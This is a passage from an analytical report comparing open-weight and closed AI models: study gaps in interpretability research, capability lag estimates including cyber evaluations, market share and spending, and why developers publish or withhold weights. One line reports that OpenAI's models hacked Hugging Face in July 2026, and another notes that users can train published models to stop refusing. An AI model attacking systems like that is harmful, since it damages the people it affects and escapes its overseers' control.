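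Exhaustive tests can reveal failures that a few good examples would hide. In 2023, Bills and colleagues asked GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, then tested how well the descriptions predicted the neurons' activity. Feldhus and Kopf report that only about 1,000 descriptions scored 0.8 or more on a scale from 0 to 1.

Results from small models are also easier to replicate. A student with one graphics card can check a published result on GPT-2, or train several copies of a small model from different random starting points to see whether the same circuit forms each time. Nobody outside a few companies can do this with a frontier model. When researchers study the same model, their results are also comparable. If a new method gives a different result on GPT-2 small, the method is the likely cause, because the model hasn't changed. A method that fails on a small model, where researchers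 can check almost everything, is a poor candidate for a big one.

These arguments are strongest for developing methods and for questions about learning, and much weaker for behaviour that small models don't show. Researchers can't learn how a model plans a week-long software project by studying one that loses track after ten minutes. Christopher Potts, a Stanford linguist and computer scientist who defends interpretability research, urges the field in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) to analyse problems that matter, not only toy problems that show how a method works. Much of the safety value of findings from small models depends on a separate question, whether they hold in large ones.

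### Research inside very large open models

Some groups have studied much larger models. The February 2025 study of semantic routing used DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model released only a month earlier. It examined whether the meaning of a text influences which experts the router selects, and trained a sparse autoencoder on R1's activations to see how the routing patterns arise. Saving the router's choices takes far less storage than saving activations, since each token needs only eight expert numbers per layer instead of a vector of 7,168 numbers. A routing study can therefore cover a lot of text without storing much data, although someone still has to run the model.

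*Assembly of Experts* builds new models by combining the weights of existing DeepSeek models. By May 2025 DeepSeek had released six models with the same architecture, so their weights correspond one to one. Combining them takes far less computation than training a model, and comparing the hybrids with their parent models can show which behaviour comes from which set of weights.

These examples show that researchers can study the internals of very large models, but not how common such work is. According to the June 2026 copy of NDIF's homepage, more than 110 papers have used NDIF or NNsight. But NNsight can also run GPT-2 on a laptop, so some of those papers may have studied only small models.

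The computation itself can be surprisingly cheap. Suppose a team wants activations from GLM-5 for a billion tokens. A run takes roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter and token, so the job needs

2 × (40 × 10⁹) × 10⁹ = 8 × 10¹⁹ operations

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16 bits. At a fifth of that speed, the job takes about 110 GPU-hours, or less than five hours on 24 GPUs. At a few dollars per GPU-hour, it costs hundreds of dollars. Mistakes and repeated runs would multiply the cost, but a funded laboratory would find paying for the job easier than getting 24 connected GPUs at once, writing code that works across them, and storing the activations.

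### How much of the study gap is cost, and how much is choice

The study gap can be split once more. Let *F* be the score of the best open model that a group's own hardware can run. Then

*O* − *S* = (*O* − *F*) + (*F* − *S*)

The part *O* − *F* is due to cost. The rest is choice, whether for good scientific reasons or out of habit.

Most of the recent papers in the 2024 survey studied no model that scored 40% or more on MMLU. By their developers' own figures, Llama 3.1 405B scored about 85%, Gemma 2 27B about 75% and Mistral 7B about 60%. A group that studied a model at 40% in late 2024 was thus 45 points behind Llama 3.1 405B, the best open model. It could have made up about 20 of those points with Mistral 7B, whose 15 GB of weights fit on a 24 GB consumer card, or about 35 with Gemma 2 27B, whose 54 GB fit on one 80 GB card. So choice accounted for roughly half to three quarters of the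 gap, depending on the hardware. This rough calculation ignores publication delay. It also counts every study of Pythia as a choice, although Pythia scores close to guessing and researchers use it for its checkpoints.

Epoch AI found in August 2025 that open models small enough to run on a consumer GPU match the performance of frontier models within about a year. The finding is based on benchmark scores, and small models may do better on benchmarks than in everyday use. Still, it means that researchers on a tight budget can avoid very weak models as long as they keep switching to new ones.

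The 2026 comparison of autoencoder designs used Llama-3.1-8B, which was then almost two years old. Its researchers trained their own autoencoders, so they didn't depend on existing dictionaries. Qwen3-8B, released in April 2025, would have needed the same storage because its activation vectors have the same width. Storage therefore doesn't explain the choice of the older model, though comparability with earlier work may well justify it.

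Cost matters most above about 70 billion parameters, where a group needs several machines and people who know how to run them. NDIF removes much of that obstacle for patching and probing, at least for researchers with a US connection who study the models it hosts. It helps less with training dictionaries on the newest open models, where more money for computing would help. Many groups still study models far smaller than a single GPU can run, and they would probably benefit more from up-to-date tools and ready-made dictionaries for new small models.

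## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Researchers can narrow the study gap by picking better models, but only as far as the best open model. Most estimates from 2026 put that model three to ten months behind the best closed one. The range is wide partly because open models do better on some tasks than on others, and partly because analysts measure the lag differently.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

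A single benchmark can only track the gap for a limited time. Weak models all score near the bottom of a hard test, and strong models all score near the top of an easy one. Epoch AI therefore calculates the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by fitting a statistical model to the results of many benchmarks at once. In simplified form, it assumes that

score of model *m* on benchmark *b* ≈ σ(*α*_b (*θ*_m − *D*_b))

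Here *θ*_m is the model's capability, *D*_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α*_b is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores about half. This lets the index compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks.

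The scale is arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. The scores are uncertain by several points. In Epoch AI's May 2026 data, for example, the open-weight model Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scores 151.6, with a range from 148.4 to 159.3.

### From points to months

The lag in months is the time since closed models first surpassed the best open one. Kimi K2.6, an open model, came out on 20 April 2026. GPT-5 scores 150.0, below Kimi K2.6, but Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released on 18 November 2025, scores 153.5, above it. Closed models therefore passed Kimi K2.6's level five months before its release.

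The count could also start in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, the model Kimi K2.6 caught up with. This gives a lag of more than eight months for the same open model and the same scores. Epoch AI uses the first method. Neither is wrong, but the choice can change the answer by months because the frontier moves in jumps.

Dividing the gap in ECI points by the yearly rise in the best score gives a rough estimate of the lag in years. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. At that rate, a gap of 8 points corresponds to about seven months.

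### Epoch AI's two estimates

In October 2025, Epoch AI reported that open models had trailed closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average gap in points was 7, with an interval from 0 to 14.

An open model counted as having caught up if its score was not statistically significantly different from the closed model's. DeepSeek-V2 caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months, with a score of 125 to GPT-4's 126. At times the gap closed completely, as in the summer of 2024, when Llama 3.1 405B, at 128, was statistically level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The gap reopened when OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

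The second estimate covers 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open model so far and found the most recent date when the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, and the gap averaged 8 points, with a 90% interval from 7 to 11 points.

The test for catching up is generous. Epoch AI resampled the benchmark results many times, recalculated the index each time, and counted the open model as level with the closed one if it won in at least 5% of the resamples. When Epoch AI required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose from four months to six, close to the seven months from the rough conversion.

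The increase from three months to four is weak evidence that open models are falling further behind. One figure is an average over almost three years and the other over five months, the averaging methods differ, and four months lies within the interval for the three-month estimate.

Epoch AI says its 2026 figure may be too low because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers haven't seen, and because companies don't always release their best closed models. For interpretability, the figure may also be too low because developers sometimes offer a new model through an API before they publish its weights, and outsiders can't study its internals without them. The Japanese news site @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* summarises a September 2026 review by the analyst firm RedMonk, which found that this delay has been getting longer overall.

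### Counting threshold by threshold

Another method measures the lag on one benchmark at a time, so it doesn't need a combined index. The analyst picks score thresholds, usually 5 percentage points apart, and finds the first closed model and the first open model to reach each one. The time between the two models' releases is one measurement of the lag.

OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, passed several benchmark thresholds. DeepSeek R1 passed several of the same ones on 20 January 2025, 130 days (4.3 months) later.

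A 2026 analysis applied this method to 17 benchmarks and obtained about 110 data points. If the same two models were paired at several thresholds on one benchmark, the analysis counted the pair once. It also dropped a threshold if some untested model would probably have reached it first. Claude Opus 4.7 made these judgements, and the analysts sometimes overruled it, always to include a data point it had excluded.

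The lag was roughly 4 to 6 months on the nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on the eight private ones. In both groups, it was smallest around January 2025, when R1 came out, and has grown since. The two groups have no benchmarks in common, so their agreement is some evidence that the trend is real.

A lag can be dated to when the closed model took the lead or to when an open model caught up. The 4.3 months between o1-preview and R1, for example, could describe September 2024 or January 2025. The forward-looking version uses the first date and answers the question people usually care about, which is how long open models will take to match today's best closed model. But it can't be measured yet for recent closed models. Only the leads that closed quickly can be counted, because the long ones haven't closed yet, so recent lags look too short. The 2026 analysis therefore used the backward-looking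 version, which dates each lag to the open model's release. The drawback is that one release can close some very old leads. Kimi K2.5 produced a data point of about ten months on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, although it was less than ten months behind overall.

The analysts acknowledged several biases:

- A model can pass a threshold by luck. Benchmarks usually test more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances to get there early.
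- People who run private benchmarks often send their questions to outside hosting companies instead of a Chinese developer's own API. A faulty installation there can lower an open model's score.
- Some "private" tests aren't fully private. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath problems, for example, which may have raised closed scores.
- Many of the older public scores came from the developers themselves.

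The first three biases make the lag look longer than it is. But the analysts speculate that the lag is longer on real work than on any benchmark, because large closed developers have more customers to learn from.

### Cybersecurity and furniture

The lag on a broad index is a poor guide to the lag on any one skill. Cybersecurity has the best measurements, because governments want to know how long defenders have before anyone can download a model that is good at hacking.

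The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on hacking tasks in two formats. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, each testing a specific skill. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) released in June 2026, did about as well on them as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex from four months earlier.

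The higher figure comes from simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. One takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten attempts, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. A model can also stall because it fails to keep to a long plan, even if it can carry out the next step.

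In 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in similar internal tests, so the gap in cybersecurity had narrowed. But in April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps AISI has recorded. GLM-5.2 matched a model from February, which doesn't show how soon an open model will equal those two. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks at its release, but still significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

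The measured lag of its successor, GLM-5.3, depends heavily on the test. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a benchmark on finding known security flaws, and beat both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On that benchmark alone, open models had no lag in August 2026. In October, Epoch AI published a version of its index that covers only cyber skills. GLM-5.3 was the top open-weight model, but Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, placed it level with closed models from six to seven months earlier.

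The lag was similar on a task unrelated to hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which models answer questions about 60 photos of IKEA furniture at various stages of assembly. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open models were about seven months behind. The test covers only three pieces of furniture.

### The leading open-weight models

In early December 2026, the leading open-weight model on general benchmarks was probably Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimated that on 3 December it was 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. In October, GLM-5.3 was the leading open-weight model on cyber skills.

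Most of the other large open models are Chinese too. @IT mentions Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max, whose largest version has 2.4 trillion parameters and a licence that restricts commercial use. American exceptions include Thinking Machines' Inkling, Nvidia's Nemotron models and Reflection AI's Beam.

Kimi K3.1 Pro also shows why a lag in months should be reported with a score. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that in November 2026 it scored 47 on the Intelligence Index, a ranking by the company Artificial Analysis that combines several benchmarks. Claude Fable 5.2, the best publicly available model, scored 65. A three-month lag can coexist with an 18-point gap because a backward-looking lag measures how long ago closed models were at a given level, not how much they have improved since.

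### Are open models catching up?

Nathan Lambert, who works on the open OLMo models at the Allen Institute for AI, argued in February that open models remain about six months behind closed ones, even though each strong open release sets off the same excited discussion (Lambert 2026, *Open models in perpetual catch-up*). He expected the gap to stay between six and nine months. He counts himself among the strongest advocates of open models, so he has no obvious motive to play them down. He is also surprised that they keep up so well, given how much more the leading American companies spend on research.

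In August, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* They work at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries. They divided the history of language models into three eras, chose benchmarks to suit each, and measured how long open models took to match the era's first leading closed model.

| Era | Closed model | Open model that matched it | Months |
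|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | About 17 |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | DeepSeek R1, May 2025 version | 8.5 |
| Agentic | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 |

The 17 months is calculated from March 2023, when OpenAI offered GPT-3.5 Turbo to developers. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time halves with each era.

Three data points are few for a trend, and the third depends on where the era starts. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Claude Opus 4.5 on their own benchmarks, and GLM-5.2 took six months to pass it. Using that pair in the last row would make the series 17, 8.5 and 6 months, which still falls but no longer halves each time.

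Their measure also differs from Lambert's. He compares the best open model with the best closed model at the time, while they measure how long open models take to match a particular closed model, which may no longer be the best by then. Llama 3.1 405B caught up with one such model after 17 months, in July 2024, and Epoch AI rated it level with the frontier that same summer. The measured lag also depends on what counts as a match. By the threshold method, DeepSeek caught up with o1-preview in 4.3 months, because R1 reached several of o1-preview's scores on individual benchmarks. Cloutier and colleagues required the average over all their benchmarks to match, which took until R1's next version.

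A constant lag and a closing one are also hard to tell apart in the data. The gap in points equals the number of points the frontier gains per year multiplied by the lag in years. At 14 points a year, a steady six-month lag is a gap of 7 points. If the frontier sped up to 20 points a year, the same lag would be a gap of 10 points, and open models would appear to be losing ground on a chart of scores even though they were still six months behind.

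If open models halve their lag from six months to three over two years, they make up 3.5 points. Closed models gain 28 points in that time, so open models have to gain 31.5, which is only about 12% faster. Nobody could reliably detect that difference over a few months when a single model's score is uncertain by more than 3.5 points.

The existing series don't agree either. AISI found a narrower gap in 2026 than in 2025, while the threshold analysis found a wider one than in January 2025. That date may be a misleading starting point, because R1 followed a new kind of model unusually quickly. The evidence fits Lambert's view better than a steady halving. Open models have kept pace with a fast-moving frontier but have reached it only at a few moments.

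### Training towards benchmarks

All of these estimates depend on benchmarks, and developers can train for benchmarks without copying the questions. Much of today's training is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks in a simulated setting (an environment), a program checks the results, and training makes successful behavior more likely. A developer who builds environments that closely resemble a public benchmark will raise a model's score more than its general ability.

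Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, presumes that the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than the American ones, since it helps them to look close behind. He calls it naive to explain their results by this alone, because their models are also strong in practice. But he finds the models less robust, for example on long texts, and far behind on a few unusual tests such as ARC-AGI-2. The threshold analysis is consistent with this, since the lag is roughly twice as long on private benchmarks as on public ones.

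Cloutier and colleagues similarly concede that they still prefer Claude Fable 5 for daily work, even though Kimi K3 may score higher on their combined benchmarks. Part of the reason is the software around the model, which a test of the model alone would not measure.

Lambert expects the gap to depend increasingly on data. Coding has suited trailing developers because so much code is public, but closed developers are now moving into law, accounting and healthcare, where the data is private. The leading American companies pay very high prices for new environments, and trailing companies buy the same ones later at a steep discount. This would keep the lag fairly constant as long as the sellers keep selling.

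### Distillation from closed models

To distil a closed model, a developer sends it many prompts, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer needs only an account, not the closed model's weights. The answers are more useful for training when they include the reasoning that led to them, which is one reason companies hide or summarise their models' chains of thought.

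Distillation can't begin until the model being copied is available, and the copy has trouble surpassing the original on the skills it copied. Heavy distillation would therefore keep open models close behind closed ones.

How much distillation contributes is disputed. Lambert wrote in February that constant distillation probably explains a large part of the catch-up, but that it matters less as reinforcement learning takes over, because the model then learns from its own attempts. In April he added that people who treat distillation as the main cause overlook the importance of environments. *GLM-5.3*, from his newsletter Interconnects, gives a simpler explanation for Z.ai's results, which is that the company is very good at its work and has a line of GLM models going back to 2021.

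In late July 2026, less than a week after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, the White House stepped up its accusations of illicit distillation and suggested sanctions or a ban on American companies using Chinese models, according to @IT. Several leading Chinese developers deny relying on distillation.

Closed developers have meanwhile made it harder to catch up. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic described stronger defences in October, and that tighter American export rules had cut the supply of rented chips that some Chinese companies depended on. It estimated that the lag could grow from three to six months to as much as nine. Raschka's figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro a few weeks later was 93 days, or about three months, which doesn't show the lag growing yet. But a model released in the autumn would mostly reflect earlier training, so the 2027 releases will be the test of that forecast.

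### Both gaps for one model

Epoch AI's scores put the open–closed gap and the study gap on one scale. Gemma 2 9B is a good example because researchers often choose it for its ready-made dictionaries. It was the largest model in the letter-counting study that Datta and colleagues published in April 2026. The sums below use Epoch AI's May 2026 data, but Epoch AI did not report them.

| Model | ECI score |
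|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro, best closed (*C*) | 159.35 |
| Kimi K2.6, best open (*O*) | 151.60 |
| Gemma 2 9B, studied (*S*) | 119.51 |

*C* − *S* = (*C* − *O*) + (*O* − *S*)

39.84 = 7.75 + 32.09

Withheld weights accounted for about a fifth of the studied model's distance from the frontier, and the choice of a weaker open model accounted for the rest.

Measured in months, the result is only a lower bound. GPT-4, released on 14 March 2023, scored 125.96, so closed models had passed Gemma 2 9B's level by then. They may have passed it earlier, but OpenAI's text-davinci-003, from November 2022, has no ECI score to compare. On 28 May 2026, Gemma 2 9B was at least 38 months behind the closed frontier. Kimi K2.6 was about six months behind on the same date, if a closed model counts as ahead whenever its score is higher. The study gap is the difference between the two, at least 32 months.

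The study gap would still be much larger than the open–closed gap if the researchers had chosen their model a year before the paper appeared, in late May 2025. The best closed model then was OpenAI's o3, at 147.27, and the best open one was the new version of DeepSeek R1, at 142.19. The open–closed gap was 5 points and the study gap was 23, again more than four times as large. The individual scores are uncertain by several points, but no plausible error would make the open–closed gap the larger of the two.

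By 2026, a group with one 80 GB GPU could have studied a much more capable model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025. It fits on such a card because OpenAI published most of its weights in a 4-bit format. It scores 140.79, so studying it would have cut the study gap from 32 points to 11, but the group would have had to write more of its own tools.

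## Who uses and pays for closed models, and why developers withhold weights

Open models that trail the frontier by a few months are good enough for a lot of paid work. By September 2026 they processed most of the tokens on OpenRouter and on Vercel's AI Gateway, two services that pass requests from customers' software on to many different models. Customers of both services still spent most of their money on closed models. Which models matter most to study therefore depends on what one counts, and people often confuse four measures:

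- Tokens processed, the amount of text that models read and write. A program that rereads a long document at every step uses an enormous number.
- Money spent, which depends on the price per token as well as the number of tokens.
- People or companies using a product, however little each of them uses it.
- Investment raised, which reflects what investors expect a developer to earn later.

The first two are linked by price. If open models have a share *s* of the tokens and cost *p* times as much per token as closed ones, their share of spending is

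*sp* / (*sp* + 1 − *s*)

### OpenRouter in 2025

In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) studied daily data from OpenRouter for May to September 2025, when it handled roughly 1% of the market for text models sold through APIs. Closed models accounted for about 80% of the tokens and 96% of the revenue. Weighted by use, they cost about six times as much as open models. If open models have 21% of the tokens and cost 16% as much as closed ones, they receive 4% of spending, which is consistent with closed models' 96% share of revenue.

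Nagle and Yue estimated the revenue figures by multiplying each model's tokens by its lowest listed price, rather than taking them from accounts. By that method, customers spent $2.7 million on Anthropic's models in the week of 14 September and $76,000 on those of DeepSeek, the open developer with the highest revenue.

Quality only partly explains why people use closed models. Open models averaged about 90% of the closed models' score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and some popular closed models were weaker and more expensive than an open alternative. For example, Alibaba's Qwen 235B beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on science and coding tests at about a tenth of the price, but people used GPT-4.1 far more.

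Nagle and Yue also fitted a regression and estimated that an open model gets 63% to 88% less use than a closed one of similar price and benchmark scores. They present this as a description, not as proof that openness puts buyers off, because brand and reliability also differ between the two groups. The result lost statistical significance when they let the effect of benchmark scores differ between open and closed models.

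They offer two kinds of explanation for why buyers stayed. Some buyers may have had good reasons that benchmarks don't capture:

- Closed models may be more reliable or safer in daily use.
- A company that has tuned its prompts and software to one model pays to move to another.
- A large vendor gives the customer someone to hold responsible.
- Some buyers worry about foreign-trained models or unfamiliar hosting companies.

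Other buyers may not have noticed the cheaper models, or may have preferred a well-known name or misunderstood what an open model is. A company can run an open model on its own servers and keep its data there, but in Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, Nagle describes a common fear that using an open model makes private data public.

The study could not separate these explanations.

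### Open models take most of the tokens in 2026

Within a year, open models went from a fifth of OpenRouter's tokens to well over half. The investor Tunguz put their share at 69% in June 2026, counting only tokens from models he could identify as open or closed. In *The Current State of AI Tokenomics*, Peter Walker, OpenRouter's head of insights, gives about 60% for late September. The two figures are probably based on different sets of tokens, so they don't show a decline.

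The open-weight share on Vercel started lower and rose faster. The June and July figures below come from Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) and *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). The August figure comes from Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026), and the September figure comes from Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Chart of the Week*. The last column applies the formula above in reverse.

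| Service and period | Open share of tokens | Open share of spending | Implied price relative to other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, May–September 2025 | 21% | 4% | About a sixth |
| Vercel, June 2026 | 29% | Just under 4% | About a tenth |
| Vercel, July 2026 | 36% | 8.6% | About a sixth |
| Vercel, August 2026 | 56% | 14% | About an eighth |
| Vercel, September 2026 | 71% | 23% | About an eighth |
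| OpenRouter, late September 2026 | 60% | 26% | About a quarter |

Vercel values every request at the developer's list price, so its spending figures are estimates too. In June and July it counted only four open developers that serve their own models on the gateway: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. This excluded models such as Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss, so the true open share was somewhat higher. Vercel also revises earlier months, and has raised its April figure from 11% to 13%.

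Much of the growth in tokens comes from software agents, which work through a task in many steps and send the model a long history each time. According to Walker, agents overtook humans as OpenRouter's main source of tokens on 6 February 2026. A few heavy users can therefore shift the token share substantially. In June, open models had 29% of Vercel's tokens, but only about one in eight of its enterprise customers ran one in production. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, found that open models led on OpenRouter in tokens but not in requests, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*.

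Spending on closed models also grew, roughly quadrupling in a year, while spending on open models grew about fortyfold from a much smaller base. In the September 2025 week that Nagle and Yue describe, the ten largest developers' closed models brought in $4.2 million and their open models $142,000. Walker's later figures, 164 trillion tokens a week at $0.14 per million, imply weekly spending of about $23 million, with $17 million going to closed models and $6 million to open ones.

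On Vercel's gateway, a customer can switch models by changing one line of code, and customers moved a great deal of routine work to open models within months. So habit and ignorance, two of Nagle and Yue's explanations, can't have been very strong reasons for them to stay with closed models. But in July, Anthropic collected more than 80% of the money spent on coding agents, while DeepSeek processed nearly a third of the coding tokens. Customers who could easily have switched were still paying far more for some of the work, which suggests that they saw a difference in quality that benchmarks understate.

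Anthropic's share of Vercel's total spending has since fallen from 65% in July to about 32% in the November edition of the index, compared with nearly 15% for OpenAI, according to Clubic's *IA : les nouveaux modèles deviennent obsolètes en seulement six semaines, selon Vercel*.

### What routing services miss

OpenRouter's and Vercel's data exclude conversations in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, companies that buy directly from a closed developer, and open models that people run on their own hardware. The first two omissions undercount closed use and the third undercounts open use, so the true shares could be higher or lower. Routing services also attract customers who want to switch between models, which probably makes open models look more popular than they are elsewhere.

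Nagle and Yue use industry estimates that only about 20% of OpenAI's revenue in 2025 came from the API. The other 80%, including ChatGPT subscriptions, can't appear in any routing service's figures.

Closed models' lead over open ones is smaller when measured by the number of companies using them than by spending. Mozilla reported in July 2026 that 73% of large enterprises had adopted closed models and 57% had adopted open ones. These figures add up to 130%, so at least 30% of the companies must use both. A company counts as a user of open models whether it runs its whole business on one or tried one in a single department.

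### Revenue and investment

Nagle and Yue's data also allow a rough comparison of revenue in 2025. They cite Epoch AI's estimates that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $10 billion a year in May and $12 billion in July. Their preferred estimate of the whole market for API access to text models is $35.1 billion for the year, projected from a survey of 150 companies. If open models had the same 4% share of that market as they had on OpenRouter, their revenue would have been about $1.5 billion in total, including the part kept by hosting companies, and OpenAI's alone would have been about eight times as much. None of these figures is audited, and Nagle and Yue's other two estimates of the market are $42.7 billion and $60.4 billion.

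Moonshot AI was among the best-paid developers of open models in Vercel's data for July 2026. Its share of spending had just quadrupled to 2.3%, but Anthropic's share was 28 times as large.

Nagle and Yue cite a forecast of $520 billion in capital spending on AI infrastructure for 2025, more than 1% of American GDP. That is about 15 times their estimate of the API market that year, so companies were building mainly for revenue they hoped to earn later. The forecast doesn't divide the money between open and closed developers. It helps in judging who can afford to train the next frontier model, but not which models people use now.

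### Why developers withhold weights

Training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and the developer has to earn that back. Let *F* be the cost of training, *c* the cost of processing a million tokens, and *p* the price that customers pay for them. The developer breaks even after selling

*F* / (*p* − *c*) million tokens

Publishing the weights shrinks *p* − *c*, because any company with enough GPUs can then sell the same model without having paid *F*. In 2025, 16 companies offered DeepSeek-V3 through OpenRouter, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. Open models cost an average of $0.23 per million tokens, and closed models cost $1.86.

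If $0.23 is close to the cost of running either kind of model, a closed developer keeps about $1.63 per million tokens and recovers a $1 billion training run after about 610 trillion tokens. With a margin of two cents, it would need 50,000 trillion. The closed developer's real margin is probably smaller than $1.63, since its models may well be larger and cost more to run, but the difference between the two cases is large enough to be a major reason for withholding weights.

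Anyone who downloads a model's weights can also see its design, including how many layers and experts it has, and a competitor can retrain the model or combine it with others. Closed developers treat the weights, architecture and training data as trade secrets, but competitors can still distil a closed model by training their own model on its outputs.

Developers also withhold weights to limit misuse. A developer that runs its own model can monitor requests, close accounts and correct a fault for every user at once. It loses these options when it publishes the weights, and it can't withdraw the copies people have downloaded. Users can also train a published model to stop refusing requests. Yoav Artzi, a computer scientist at Cornell, accepts that the safeguards on closed models aren't foolproof, but compares publishing weights to leaving a pistol on the table and withholding them to locking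 it in a cabinet (Artzi 2026, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*). He adds that a few large developers are easier to regulate, and that a victim has someone to hold liable, as Hugging Face had when OpenAI's models hacked it in July 2026.

Commercial interests and safety concerns both give developers reason to withhold weights, so it is hard to tell which matters more. How developers treat old models is a partial test. TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models* reports that use of a typical model on Vercel's gateway peaks within four weeks of launch and has a half-life of about six weeks. A developer that only wanted to recover its costs could publish a model's weights once most customers had left. The risk of misuse is also a weak reason to withhold a model that is no more capable than one people can already download. If a developer still withholds such a model, the most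 likely remaining reason is that its successors share much of its design.

### Why other developers publish theirs

Nagle and Yue consider the existence of strong open models a puzzle for economic theory. Volunteer work doesn't explain it, since companies made every heavily used model in the study.

Some of these companies earn their money from other businesses. When Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in an open letter that Meta lost no revenue by publishing its models because it didn't sell access to them. Nvidia sells chips, and Artzi suggests that it gains when many companies train and run models but none is big enough to design its own chips.

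Other developers publish the weights and also sell access. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 cost customers more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models on Vercel's gateway, and they accounted for almost all of the growth in open models' share of spending in July. A developer can charge for being the first or most reliable host even if competitors may copy the service.

Publishing weights also attracts users who would never send their data to the developer. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* lists privacy, cost, and the ability to inspect and modify a model among the reasons customers choose open models. This matters especially to Chinese developers. Walker reports that providers headquartered in the United States serve 44% of the tokens on Chinese-built models. The developers may earn little from that traffic, but they gain a reputation and users they could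 hardly have reached otherwise.

Artzi thinks Chinese industrial policy probably also supports these releases. He stresses that this is speculation, because outsiders can't tell how much of the companies' money comes from the state.

### Dependence on a few developers

Outside researchers who want a large, current model rely on a few companies. About two thirds of the open-weight tokens on OpenRouter in September 2026 ran on Chinese models. Open models had a 29% share on Vercel's gateway in June, and DeepSeek alone made up 22.6 percentage points of that. According to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*), the five most-used models on OpenRouter in the week of 5 October all came from Chinese companies and processed 47.9% of all tokens.

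Such a list can change quickly, as Meta's case shows. Mozilla credits Llama 3.1 with helping to force down prices across the market in 2024, and Llama models appear throughout the interpretability literature. But in July 2025, a year after his letter in favour of openness, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open sourced. In June 2026, no Llama model was among the five models that processed the most tokens on OpenRouter.

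When a developer stops publishing weights, researchers keep the models they have already downloaded but can't get the successors. Llama 3.1 405B is as available for patching experiments as it was in 2024. If every developer stopped publishing weights, the gap between open and closed models would grow as fast as the frontier advances, by about 14 ECI points a year. The study gap is so large that this would hardly affect most interpretability papers at first, but it would hurt the few groups that work on the largest models and anyone who hoped to join them.

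### The 2026 debate over restrictions

In late July 2026, around the time the White House suggested sanctions or a ban on Chinese models, Artzi complained that self-interest dominated every side of the discussion. Cheap open models threaten the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic, and the American government sees a risk to its industrial lead. Nvidia and Hugging Face would profit from openness, and academics depend on it for their research. Artzi includes himself among the academics and discloses that he also works for Google DeepMind.

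He finds good arguments on both sides, even when the people making them have an interest in the outcome. Besides the case for control, he argues that a variety of models prevents a few companies from gaining too much power, and that people keep more privacy if they can run a model on their own devices. His main worry about openness is funding. Open-source software depends on donated labour, but training a model also takes costly hardware and energy, and nobody has shown who would pay for that if commercial or state support ended.

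A ban on companies using Chinese models would first affect American hosting services. Whether it also covered universities would depend on its wording, which would matter to shared services such as NDIF, which hosts DeepSeek-R1. A ban on publishing American weights would remove models such as Beam and gpt-oss and make researchers more dependent on Chinese ones.

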